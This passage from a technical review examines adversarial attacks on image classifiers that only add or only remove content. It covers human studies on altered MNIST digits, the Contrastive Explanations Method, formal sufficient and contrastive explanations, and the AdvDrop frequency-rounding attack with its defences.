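The researchers then asked 40 people to label 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. They counted an edit as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label. All the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

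Automatic edits of about 26 pixels changed the digit people read roughly half the time. Of the 100 edited digits, people kept the original label for 34 and reached no consensus on 18. The 2019 text reports 48 successful edits and the 2020 text reports 55. Only 48 brings the total to 100, so it is probably the right figure under the 70% rule. The 2019 results table also gives 55%, perhaps because the researchers elsewhere used the most common answer to decide whether a label had changed.

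JSMA's successful additions changed more pixels than this on average, so its cap easily allowed enough changes to alter the digit itself. People still read most JSMA images correctly because JSMA picks pixels for their effect on the network, and those pixels usually don't form the missing part of another digit.

The same researchers also tested edits with an L∞ limit.

| Limit on each pixel's change | Made by | Edits that changed the label people gave |
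|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | computer | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | computer | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

A one-way rule should make the last result much harder to achieve. With a limit of 0.4, a two-sided attacker can fade an unwanted stroke from 1 to 0.6 and raise the background around it from 0 to 0.4, so the stroke stands out by only 0.2. A remove-only attacker can fade the stroke to 0.6 but has to leave the background at 0. An add-only attacker can raise the background to 0.4 but has to leave the stroke at 1. In both cases the stroke stands out by 0.6, three times as much as under the two-sided attack, and stays clearly visible. None of the studies tested this on people.

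When an attack can change whole pixels, restricting it to only adding or only removing content doesn't prevent it from changing the digit people see, since erasing alone can turn an 8 into a clean 3. By contrast, turning the 3 into a 5 on a seven-segment display requires both erasing and drawing.

### When is the classifier wrong?

Most attack programs count a success whenever the network's prediction changes. This assumes the correct label stays the same, which isn't true if the attack turns the image into another digit. The table shows what should count as an error after an attacker erases part of an 8.

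| What people read | Network answers "8" | Network answers "3" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | correct | error |
| 3 | error | correct |
| No agreement | no clear answer | no clear answer |

If people and the network both read a 3, the network has read the image correctly, because nothing left in it shows that it was once an 8. The attacker may still have done harm, for example by altering a number on a form, but a careful human reader wouldn't have prevented it either. The form would need some other protection, such as a second copy of the number.

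If an edit makes people read an 8 as a 3 but the network still outputs "8", an ordinary robustness test would count this as a success for the defence. The 2020 study tested networks on edits that changed few pixels but did change people's answers. An undefended network gave the new label 80% of the time, while five networks designed to resist attacks gave it only 27% to 58% of the time. One of the five was an analysis-by-synthesis model, which compares an image with digits it can generate itself.

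A network can be provably robust and still misread altered digits. One network was proven to keep the correct original label on at least 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 50 digits edited by hand within that limit, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the original label, and people gave 88% of these digits a new one.

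A better distance measure wouldn't easily solve the problem. The 2020 paper proves that constructing an ideal one is at least as hard as building a perfect classifier. Under an ideal measure, every image of a digit would be closer to all other images of that digit than to an image of any different digit. Anyone with such a measure could label a new image correctly by finding the closest labelled example.

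The 2015 results allow a rough estimate of how much this problem affects JSMA's success rates. If every digit people misread had really become the attacker's target, and the images in the human study were typical of successful attacks, the success rate would fall from 64.7% to about 58.6% for removing and from 97.1% to about 87.4% for adding. This overcorrects, because people also misread 4.7% of the unaltered digits. The gap between adding and removing would still be about 29 points, so changes to the digits' real identity explain little of it.

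The average could hide a larger problem for some pairs of digits. Full-strength removal raised the misreading rate by 4.8 points over unaltered digits. If all the extra errors came from the 21 pairs in which erasing segments of a seven-segment display turns one digit into the other, and all 90 pairs were equally common, the misreading rate for those 21 pairs would have risen by about 21 points. Papernot and colleagues didn't break down people's answers by pair, so this is only a possibility.

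### How to check with people

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that separates whether people still read an altered image correctly from whether they notice the change. People's most common label for the image must stay the same, the network's label must differ from it, and people must rate the altered images as no more modified than the originals, within a set tolerance. The original must also have a single correct label that the network gets right. Otherwise, an attacker could claim success when the network only switches between two reasonable readings of an ambiguous 4 or 9.

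Comparing attacked digits with the originals is useful for MNIST because even unaltered digits look blocky and have odd grey edges, so people might rate many of them as modified. The comparison shows whether people give the attacked digits higher ratings than ordinary ones.

Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks on photographs with 346 people, and none met the study's standard for going unnoticed. The attacks changed colours or used image generators, so the result doesn't apply to erased digits. But it does show why researchers shouldn't rely on their own impression that a change is hard to see.

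To check an attack on digits, researchers should show each altered image, mixed in with unaltered digits, to several people who haven't seen the original. The possible answers should include "not a digit" and "can't tell". Otherwise, if an attacker has erased too much of a digit, people have to guess, and their guesses could look like genuine readings of another digit. The researchers should decide in advance how much agreement they require, such as the 70% used in the studies above, and then compare the network's answer with what people read. They should report images without enough agreement separately.

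One group of people should read the digits and another should judge whether the images look altered, because asking about alterations prompts people to look for specks and gaps. A comparison of adding with removing should use the same starting digits and the same targets for both attacks. Since removal fails more often, the comparison should include only cases where both attacks succeeded, with the failures reported alongside.

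A second network is a poor substitute for human readers. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large changes to images while keeping the first network's label the same. On the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 photographs, a second network still gave the right label 48.5% of the time, compared with 8% for people. The human figure comes from only 12 answers in a pilot with five participants, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval is 25%. On MNIST, the second network's accuracy stayed at 94% or above. Borji infers from this that the digits remained broadly recognisable, but the pilot didn't include digits, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that a network's accuracy can be much higher than people's.

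A study needs more answers to detect a smaller difference in reading accuracy. Detecting a drop from 95% to 90% takes about 430 independent answers for each set of images, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. If the true rates were 92% after removing content and 90% after adding it, detecting the difference would take about 3,200 answers for each type of change. Several answers from the same person, or about the same digit, aren't fully independent, so a real study would need more.

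## What do the smallest additions and deletions explain about a classifier?

A small change that only adds or only removes content can also help explain why a classifier chose a label. If one short added line makes a network read a 3 as a 5, its answer of "3" depended partly on that spot being blank. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) bases its Contrastive Explanations Method on this idea.

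They took two terms from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The three symptoms are pertinent positives. The missing sputum and chills are pertinent negatives, because their presence would point to pneumonia. For an image of a digit, the terms mean:

- **Pertinent negative:** the smallest addition of ink that changes the label.
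- **Pertinent positive:** the smallest part of the existing ink that gets the same label by itself, with the rest of the page blank.

### The two objectives

Let m be the margin of the original label over its strongest rival, and let AE(x) be the image that an autoencoder rebuilds from x. The pertinent negative is the addition δ that keeps x + δ in the add-only set and minimises

c · max(m(x + δ), −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

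The pertinent positive is the image p in the remove-only set that minimises

c · max(−m(p), −κ) + β‖p‖₁ + ‖p‖₂² + γ‖p − AE(p)‖₂²

The first term is a hinge loss, which falls as the search gets closer to its goal and then stays flat. Suppose an image of a 3 scores 9 for "3" and 7 for "5", and κ is 1. The term for the pertinent negative starts at 2c and falls to −c once "5" leads by 1, after which adding more ink doesn't lower it. The term for the pertinent positive reverses the score difference, so it stops falling once the original label leads by κ.

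The next two terms, the L1 size and the squared L2 size, keep the result small. Suppose a full unit of ink at some pixel would lower the margin by s. As long as the label hasn't flipped, raising that pixel by δ changes the first three terms by −csδ + βδ + δ², which is lowest at δ = (cs − β)/2. With the paper's β of 0.1, a pixel where cs is 0.9 rises by 0.4, while one where cs is 0.08 stays blank. The L1 term therefore removes weak changes altogether, and the L2 term discourages large changes to single pixels.

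The last term penalises unnatural images. The autoencoder compresses each 28 by 28 image to a 14 by 14 grid and rebuilds it from that grid. It was trained on ordinary digits, so it should rebuild unusual images badly. The penalty is the squared difference between the image and its rebuilt version. Dhurandhar and colleagues set γ to 100 to include the penalty and to 0 to leave it out.

### The solver

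The solver is a projected version of FISTA, a standard method for objectives with an L1 term. For the pertinent negative, it starts with no added ink and repeats four steps:

1. Take a gradient step on every term except the L1 penalty.
2. Move each pixel's change towards zero by β, and set it to zero if it is smaller than β.
3. Clip the changes to the allowed direction, as an add-only attack does.
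4. Carry on a little further in the direction of the latest update, and clip again.

If the gradient step leaves three pixels with changes of 0.25, 0.06 and −0.3, the second step turns them into 0.15, 0 and −0.2, and the clip then sets the last one to 0.

Standard FISTA shrinks each change by β times the step size, but the printed algorithm shrinks it by β itself. At the paper's initial step size of 0.01, this makes the L1 penalty effectively 100 times as strong as in the written objective, so the results should be sparser than that objective would produce.

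The solver runs 1,000 iterations for each of nine values of c. It starts with c at 0.1, multiplies it by ten after a failed run, and narrows the range by averaging after a success. It keeps the successful change with the smallest combined L1 and L2 penalty across all runs.

### The 3 that becomes a 5, and other digits

In the paper's main example, a network with 99.4% test accuracy labels an image "3". The gradient favours pixels where ink would raise the score of a rival class relative to "3", and the shrinking step discards most of them. A short horizontal line at the top of the digit remains, and adding it changes the label to "5". The pertinent positive is a part of the original ink that still looks like a 3. The full explanation is that the network labels the image "3" because those inked pixels are present and the pixels of the short line are blank.

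Adding strokes is enough to make the network classify the digit as a 5, but on a seven-segment display, turning the original digit into a 5 also requires erasing, so people might not read the result as a 5.

Dhurandhar and colleagues compared results with and without the autoencoder penalty by eye:

| Label change | Effect of the autoencoder penalty | What the display requires |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 9 | the added horizontal line is more pronounced | adding |
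| 7 to 9 | the addition is more pronounced | adding |
| 0 to 8 | extra ink makes the two holes more equal in size | adding |
| 1 to 6 | the added loop is much thicker | both |
| 6 to 4 | a few more added pixels | both |

The penalty also enlarges the pertinent positives. For a 2, the pertinent positive keeps only a small part of the tail without the penalty, but a thicker tail and more of the curve with it. The network gives both versions the original label, so the extra ink isn't needed for the classification, though it makes the explanation easier to look at.

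When fed back into the network, every pertinent positive kept the label and every pertinent negative changed it, on this dataset and two others. This is a weak test, because the solver only accepts results that meet these conditions. It shows that the search always found a result that met them, but such a result may still be a poor explanation.

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, measured the effect of the autoencoder penalty on MNIST, although their edits could both add and remove ink. They trained a separate autoencoder on each digit class. For each altered image, they divided the error of the new class's autoencoder by that of the original class's autoencoder. A ratio above 1 means the altered image still resembles the original class more. Over 1,500 altered digits, the average ratio was 1.56 without the penalty and 1.36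 with it.

The penalty helps, but the altered digits still tend to resemble their original class. Van Looveren and Klaise attribute this to the autoencoder, which was trained on all ten digits together and so can't distinguish good examples of the new label from bad ones. In one case, the network labelled an altered 5 as "3", yet the autoencoder rebuilt it as a clear 5. They replaced the penalty with one that pulls the image towards a prototype, the average encoding of five nearby training images from another class. This lowered the ratio to 1.16 and cut the average search time from 8.4 seconds to 3.1.

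### Why a pertinent positive isn't a remove-only attack

The pertinent negative is an untargeted add-only attack with a realism penalty. The pertinent positive removes ink, but its goal is to keep the label. Its size penalties apply to the ink that remains, so the search looks for roughly the largest erasure that leaves the label unchanged, whereas a remove-only attack looks for the smallest erasure that changes it.

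These two erasures can be very different. Suppose a digit has four strokes, P, Q, R and S. P, Q and R each raise the margin by 2, S lowers it by 2, and a blank page has a margin of −1.

| Strokes on the page | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R, S | 3 | original |
| P | 1 | original |
| P, S | −1 | changed |
| P, Q, S | 1 | original |

The single stroke P is a pertinent positive, so the label stays the same when the other three strokes are erased. But erasing only Q and R changes it, so protecting the pertinent positive from erasure would not prevent this attack.

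The example also shows why ink that is enough on its own can stop being enough when other strokes are put back. P is enough on a blank page because nothing there counts against the label. Putting S back adds evidence for another class, which Q and R outweigh in the full image. Real digits can contain strokes like S. In one of Dhurandhar and colleagues' 4s, a method that scores each pixel's contribution marked a small curl at the upper left as counting against "4", and the pertinent positive left the curl out.

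Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found the same effect in a photograph of a ladybug. ResNet-50 labeled the whole photograph "ladybug", and it gave the same label when all but a small set of pixels were masked. Restoring another 10 or 20 original pixels (the paper gives both numbers) changed the label to "eft", a young newt.

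One could adapt the Contrastive Explanations Method to the attacker's question by keeping the pertinent negative's hinge loss but subtracting δ from the image instead of adding it. Dhurandhar and colleagues did not run this third search.

### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Research on formal explanations distinguishes two kinds. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the label, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values can be altered to change the label while all the others stay fixed. Both must be minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped from the set, though a different set might still be smaller.

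In the four-stroke example, where each stroke is either present or erased, the abductive explanations are the pairs PQ, PR and QR, because any two of these strokes keep the margin at 1 or more. P alone is not enough when S is present and Q and R are erased. The contrastive explanations are the same three pairs, since erasing any two leaves one supporting stroke against S.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that every abductive explanation is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and the reverse also holds. If an abductive set shared no feature with some contrastive set, an attacker could change the label without touching any of the features that supposedly guarantee it. The stroke P fails to guarantee the label because it shares nothing with the contrastive set QR.

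These definitions also cover one-way attacks. If only images in the remove-only set are allowed, the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets of pixels that a remove-only attack can use. The same holds for the add-only set and add-only attacks.

A pertinent positive passes a weaker test, because it only has to produce the label against one particular background. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) call this baseline sufficiency in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. They distinguish it from probabilistic sufficiency, where the label must usually stay the same when the rest of the image takes random values, and robust sufficiency, where the label must stay the same under every allowed change to the rest of the image.

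Two tests of whether a set of pixels is sufficient for a classifier's label can give very different results. On MNIST, three existing methods found pixel sets that were robustly sufficient for about 98% of the images, meaning that the label held when every other pixel could change by up to 0.12. When every other pixel was set to zero, the same sets kept the label for only 16% to 46% of the images. A change of 0.12 lowers a full-intensity stroke only to 0.88, so the robust test never came close to erasing one. A robust test that allowed complete erasure would include setting every other pixel to zero as one of its cases.

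Bassan and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set is NP-complete for baseline sufficiency in common neural networks and, under standard assumptions, even harder for robust sufficiency, which is a stronger guarantee. A gradient search like the one for pertinent positives is therefore not guaranteed to find the smallest set.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends contrastive explanations by adding the features that must stay fixed to guarantee the new label. In the four-stroke example, erasing Q and R changes the label as long as S stays, whether or not P does. In the paper's tests on small neural networks with 7 to 60 inputs, changing the label required altering about two features on average, but guaranteeing the new label required holding about 21 others fixed.

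### Criticisms and replies

A flipped label doesn't by itself reveal which features the network uses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) separates true counterfactual explanations from false ones, which change the decision without giving any information about the concepts the model relies on. A pertinent negative could be false in this sense if its added pixels exploit a quirk of the network. It would still correctly show that ink at those pixels changes the label, but that isn't enough to conclude that the network uses the top bar to recognize a 5. Adding the same line to many other 3s would help show whether the effect is general.

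Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020), largely the same team that developed the method, accept in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* that raising pixel values in a grey-scale image can produce an addition that people can't interpret, even if the whole image looks realistic. Their later version adds recognisable features instead.

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) objects that these explanations need not correspond to realistic examples, so it uses the nearest training example with a different label instead. The 3 is then compared with a real 5. But a 5 in another person's handwriting will probably differ from the 3 along most of its strokes, with ink both added and removed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the few pixels that mattered. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*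 (2025) searches among the compressed codes an autoencoder produces for MNIST digits. Its images should look more natural, but a small change to a code can brighten some pixels and darken others, which breaks the one-way rule.

Pertinent positives have a different weakness. A fragment of a digit on a blank page is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may not reflect how it handles whole digits. Bassan and colleagues address this by training a network to pick out a sufficient set of pixels along with its label, so that its training includes partly masked images. With blank masking on MNIST, the chosen sets kept the label 96.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. The sets averaged 23.7% of the image, or about 186 pixels, which is more than the 150 ink pixels in an average digit. Many of the chosen pixels must therefore have been blank already, so keeping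 them made no difference. The method also requires training a new network, so it can't explain an existing one.

There is little evidence that people find the explanations useful. Dhurandhar and colleagues had experts judge explanations for 45 invoices that a network had sorted by fraud risk. The experts accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives, compared with 88.2% and 86.6% for two rival methods, a difference of about one or two invoices. They also accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, but there was no rival method for comparison. These ratings measure whether an explanation sounds reasonable to an expert, but the network might have relied on something else.

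*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) includes the Contrastive Explanations Method in a library of 14 methods and 18 datasets, but leaves it out of the main comparison, which tests seven other methods for explaining individual classifications. None of the seven was best on every measure. Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method was among those that changed the fewest features, but it was the slowest, at 474 seconds on average.

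## What counts as removing content from a colour photograph?

The add-only and remove-only rules work on MNIST because a blank pixel has the value 0. A colour photograph has no equivalent blank value, since black, grey and white can all be part of the scene. Lowering a pixel's red, green and blue values might add a shadow to a wall or delete a highlight from a car. Luss and colleagues, who extended the Contrastive Explanations Method to colour, point out that a background can be any colour, so raising an object's pixel values can make the object vanish. Brightening a black cat until it matches the snow behind it would count as adding under the MNIST rule, even though it removes the cat.

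Researchers have instead defined content as distance from a typical pixel value, as named attributes such as makeup or bangs, or as fine detail.

### Distance from a typical value

The simplest approach is to pick a reference value r_i for each pixel and colour channel and treat it as empty. Removing content then means moving a value towards r_i without passing it, and adding content means moving it further away. Setting r_i to 0 everywhere gives the MNIST rules. If r_i is 0.45, removing content raises a value of 0.2 and lowers a value of 0.9.

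Seldon's software version of the Contrastive Explanations Method lets users set the value that counts as empty. For MNIST, any value at or below the background works. For other data, the software can use each feature's median or mean over the training examples, but in its documentation, *CEM*, Seldon calls this naive and stresses that the choice depends on knowing the data.

An average value can still be content. If a patch of road matches the reference grey, it counts as already empty under this definition, and a remove-only attack can't change it however much the classifier relies on it. Integrated gradients, an explanation method that scores each pixel's importance, has a similar problem because it often uses black to stand for missing pixels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that any black pixel then automatically gets a score of zero.

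Filling a region with the "empty" colour can also add content. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 by 16 patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50. When half of each picture was blacked out, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ResNet-50 labelled a masked flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. The black squares hid parts of the flatworm but also formed a pattern that looks like a crossword. Other fills led to similar conclusions.

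Jain and colleagues avoided having to fill removed areas with a colour by using a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches and can skip some of them. When patches were skipped, the network usually gave the same label as before or a related one. Skipping patches truly removes content, but only someone who controls how the network processes the image can do it. An attacker who submits an ordinary image file has to put some colour in every pixel.

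The bias also appears in medical scans, where black is the normal background. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give an example in which blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed a transformer's prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They reduced the bias by replacing the network's scores z with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that predictions on masked images match those on the complete images. This corrects the network's response to black patches, but it doesn't determine which colour an attacker should use to remove content from a photograph.

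### Attributes that may only increase

Luss and colleagues define content by named attributes instead of pixel values. Each attribute has a monotonic attribute function, g_i, that gives a higher score when more of the attribute is present. Adding content means raising some scores without lowering any.

For photographs of celebrities, they used 11 attributes, including bangs, heavy makeup, an oval face and brown hair. They trained a classifier to score each one. They also trained a generator, a network that turns a short code z into a realistic face. To find a pertinent negative (the smallest addition that changes the label), the method searches for a new code z′ and image x′ that minimise

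γ · sum of max(g_i(x) − g_i(x′), 0) + β · sum of |g_i(x′)| + c · max(m(x′), −κ) + η‖x − x′‖₂² + ν‖z − z′‖₂²

The first term penalises any attribute that decreases, and the second favours changes that add few attributes. The third contains the margin m of the original label and pushes the image towards a different label. The last two keep the new image and its code close to the originals.

In one result, a young smiling man became an old smiling woman after the search added brown hair, makeup and bangs. The attribute values increased, but the pixel values could rise or fall, since dark bangs lower the values on a pale forehead and blonde bangs might raise them.

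The rule against lowering attributes is enforced only by a penalty, so the search can break it. In another result, the search turned a woman into a man partly by removing her bangs, which Luss and colleagues attribute to the use of penalties. The second term makes such removals more likely because it falls when attribute scores fall. Suppose the search lowers the score for bangs from 0.9 to 0.2. The first term rises by 0.7γ, but the second falls by 0.7β, so removing the bangs adds only 0.7(γ − β) to the total. If the other terms fall by more than that, the search removes the bangs.

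The definition also depends on which attributes someone chooses and which direction they count as more. For photographs of skin lesions, which had no labelled attributes, Luss and colleagues used features that a network had learned, such as size, roundness and darkness. The changes they list as additions include making one lesion lighter and another darker, which can't both be increases in the same attribute. They also count making a lesion smaller as an addition, though most people would call that a removal.

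In two surveys of 100 people each, participants rated these explanations slightly more useful than those from two methods that highlight parts of the image. Most of the advantage came from the additions, which participants saw described in words. The descriptions may have made the additions easier to understand, regardless of how the method defines content. For removal, the method went back to masking regions of the photograph, so it still had to fill the gaps with something.

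### AdvDrop rounds away detail

A photograph can lose fine texture and still show the same object. *AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) turns this into an attack by adapting JPEG compression, which saves space by storing fine detail less precisely. AdvDrop also reduces precision, but selects where to do so based on the effect on a classifier.

The attack repeats these steps:

1. Split the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and shift the pixel values so that they centre on zero.
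2. Apply the discrete cosine transform to each block. This rewrites the 64 pixel values as 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern. The first pattern is uniform and records the block's average brightness, and the others range from broad gradients to fine stripes.
3. Round each coefficient to the nearest multiple of a step size from a rounding table.
4. Transform the blocks back into pixels and run the classifier.
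5. Use the gradient to find which step sizes affect the classifier most usefully for the attacker, and change each by one in that direction.

All the step sizes start at 1, so the first image is almost identical to the original. A coefficient of 37 stays at 37 with a step of 1, becomes 40 with a step of 20, and becomes 0 with a step of 75. The two transforms are lossless, so all the loss comes from the rounding.

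An untargeted attack minimises the log of the correct label's probability, and a targeted attack minimises the negative log of the target's probability. (The printed update adds the sign of the gradient, which would increase these quantities, so the actual program presumably subtracts it.)

AdvDrop removes information rather than brightness. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 100 and 110. Their average is 105 and their difference is 10. If the attack drops the difference, both become 105, so one pixel gets brighter and the other darker. In a full block, every pattern except the uniform one has bright and dark parts that cancel out, so dropping such a pattern always raises some pixels and lowers others. An AdvDrop image therefore usually lies outside both the add-only and the remove-only sets defined for MNIST. Duan and colleagues describe their attack as x′ = x − δ, but they say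 that the minus sign doesn't stand for subtracting pixel values.

### Making the rounding differentiable

Ordinary rounding gives a gradient attack almost nothing to work with. Its output stays constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Duan and colleagues replace each jump with an S-shaped curve that becomes steeper as the attack proceeds. If c is a coefficient, q is its step size and t is the fractional part of c/q, the softened result is

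q · (whole part of c/q + φ(t)), with φ(t) = ½ · (1 + tanh(k(t − ½)) / (1 − α)) and k = log(2/α − 1)

The curve φ goes from 0 to 1 as t does, though the formula in the paper has an extra logarithm that would prevent this. α controls the curve's steepness. For t = 0.3, ordinary rounding gives 0, while the softened version gives 0.24 when α is 0.2, 0.10 when α is 0.01, and 0.02 when α is 0.0001. The attack lowers α gradually, so it has useful gradients at the start and nearly true rounding at the end.

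With ordinary rounding, the attack succeeded 5.0% of the time. An earlier smooth approximation raised the success rate to 65.2%, and the S-shaped curve raised it to 97.2%.

A limit ε on the rounding table controls how much detail the attack can remove. Each step size is a whole number that can differ from its starting value of 1 by less than ε, so a limit of 20 allows steps of up to 20. Rounding changes a coefficient by at most half a step. The transform preserves L2 size, so the typical pixel change in a block (the root mean square) is also at most half the largest step. This maximum is 10 brightness levels out of 255 at a limit of 20, and 50 at a limit of 100. The actual changes are usually much smaller, because most coefficients in a photograph are already close to zero and rounding them to zero changes them little.

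### Success, visibility and file size

Duan and colleagues tested AdvDrop on 2,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly.

| Limit on the rounding table | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97.20% | 98.55% |
| 60 | 99.45% | 99.85% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 100.00% |

Even the tightest limit left the attacker enough detail to remove. The targeted attack took 500 rounds, compared with 50 for the untargeted one.

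AdvDrop measured how visible its changes were with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares a neural network's internal responses to two images. By this measure, its images were closer to the originals than those made with projected gradient descent. The test had no human participants, so it doesn't show that people would fail to notice the changes.

The files also shrank by 36.32% on average at a limit of 100, while projected gradient descent made them larger. This supports describing AdvDrop as removing information. Coarse rounding leaves fewer distinct values to store, whereas an ordinary attack adds irregular detail that takes more space to store.

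Removing detail without targeting it did much less damage than AdvDrop. ResNet-50 classified 86.5% of images correctly when Duan and colleagues dropped all the high frequencies, 84.4% when they dropped the middle ones, and 30.0% when they dropped the low ones. AdvDrop also removed mostly high frequencies but fooled the network almost every time, so which details are dropped matters a great deal. AdvDrop concentrated on areas with rich texture. In a photograph of a penguin, it removed information mostly from the body, although the network relied mainly on the head.

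Duan and colleagues also tried removing information directly from the pixels by reducing the number of colour levels. Accuracy was still 93.5% with 4 bits per channel (16 levels), but fell to 11.1% with 2 bits (4 levels). They take this as a reason to work with frequencies. However, they reduced the colours uniformly, so the test doesn't show how well a colour-based attack would work if it used the network's gradient, as AdvDrop does.

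### Why denoising helps little

Many defences smooth or compress an image before classifying it, to try to remove whatever an attacker added. If an ordinary attack raises a coefficient from 37 to 43, JPEG compression with a step of 20 rounds both values to 40, so the attacker's change disappears. If AdvDrop instead rounds the 37 to 0, the same compression leaves it at 0. The defence cannot recover the original value, and compressing the rest of the image may remove other details that supported the correct label.

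In Duan and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression restored the correct label for fewer than 30% of the AdvDrop images at every quality setting, but for most of the images made with projected gradient descent at a quality of 30. Stronger compression was not a solution, because the network's accuracy on unaltered images fell below 60% at a quality of 10.

They also compared seven attacks against several defences. Four of the defences clean up the image before classification: median filtering, reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression and pixel deflection, which replaces some pixels with their neighbours.

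| Attack | Success against the four clean-up defences | Success against adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDrop | 80.0% to 95.7% | 44.5% |
| Projected gradient descent, L∞ | 62.5% to 90.7% | 41.6% |
| Projected gradient descent, L2 | 27.6% to 90.3% | 43.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 12.6% to 88.8% | 43.0% |

The comparison favours AdvDrop, which ran at its loosest limit of 100, while the L∞ attacks could change each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255. Duan and colleagues did not match the attacks for how visible their changes were. Under one of the four defences, every attack had a success rate of about 89% or more, which suggests that the defence itself damaged the images.

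Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images. Here the attackers made images to fool an ordinary network, then tested them on the adversarially trained one. Each of the seven attacks succeeded between 41.6% and 44.5% of the time. These similar rates may mostly reflect photographs that the network misclassifies even without an attack, so they are weak evidence of how well it would resist an AdvDrop attack aimed directly at it.

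Later work also suggests why compressing an image again may not help. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, found that compressing an image before an attack makes the attack more effective. On CIFAR-100, the fast gradient sign method reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.4% on ordinary images and to 8.5% on JPEG-compressed ones. They argue that compression reduces the margin by discarding some of the evidence for the correct label and bringing the image closer to another class. Compression after an attack can restore some of the margin by removing what the attacker added. Evans and colleagues tested only added perturbations, but AdvDrop fits their explanation well, because it chooses the compression that shrinks the margin most and leaves no additions of the usual kind to remove.

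A defence could also try to fill in plausible detail. Amerehi and Healy (*Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, 2025) add random noise to an image and then use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise along with the attacker's changes. This worked well against attacks on pixels and on frequencies, though it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered photographs by 8.62% on average. Their frequency attacks could strengthen patterns as well as weaken them, so the results don't separately measure how well a generator replaces detail that an attacker has only removed.

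### How later attacks compare

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvINN, an attack that drops features of the original class from a photograph and adds features of the target class. It does this by exchanging information between the photograph and a second image that represents the target class. The paper compares AdvINN with AdvDrop and other attacks, using each image's least likely class as the target.

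| Attack | ImageNet success | ImageNet LPIPS | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 90.2% | 0.216 | 100.0% | 0.086 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 91.7% | 0.062 | 99.3% | 0.067 |
| AdvDrop | 100.0% | 0.064 | 97.7% | 0.448 |
| AdvINN (best version) | 100.0% | 0.012 | 99.9% | 0.003 |

On ImageNet, AdvDrop again changed the images less than projected gradient descent did, but AdvINN's changes were about a fifth as large. On CIFAR-10, AdvDrop changed the images far more than any other attack, probably because of the size of the blocks. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide and has only 16 blocks, compared with 784 in an ImageNet photograph at the usual width of 224 pixels, so coarse rounding can damage the shape of the object.

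The attacks had different limits. Chen and colleagues list a maximum change of 8/255, or about 0.03, for every attack, but AdvDrop's largest change was 0.07 on ImageNet and 0.46 on CIFAR-10. AdvDrop limits the rounding steps, which doesn't keep each pixel's change within 8/255.

Chen and colleagues also argue that dropping information works poorly for targeted attacks, because a network is less likely to be confident in a new class when the image contains less information. Their ImageNet results don't support this, since AdvDrop reached the least likely class every time. The objection fits CIFAR-100 better, where AdvDrop succeeded 90.7% of the time.

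### What coarser rounding adds

AdvDrop's rounding can create visible patterns that were not in the photograph. Chen and colleagues object to these artefacts and attribute them to splitting the image into blocks before the transform.

The blocks can become visible in a smooth stretch of sky. Suppose the brightness rises by one level per pixel, from 100 to 107 across one block and from 108 to 115 across the next. If the attack keeps only each block's average, the blocks become flat at 103.5 and 111.5. The photograph has lost detail, but it now has a step of 8 levels at the boundary, where the original rose by only 1. A classifier could respond to that new edge as well as to the missing gradient.

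Rounding can also strengthen a pattern. With a step of 60, a coefficient of 37 rounds up to 60, which makes that pattern 62% stronger. AdvDrop reduces how many different values the image can contain, but it doesn't necessarily weaken every feature.

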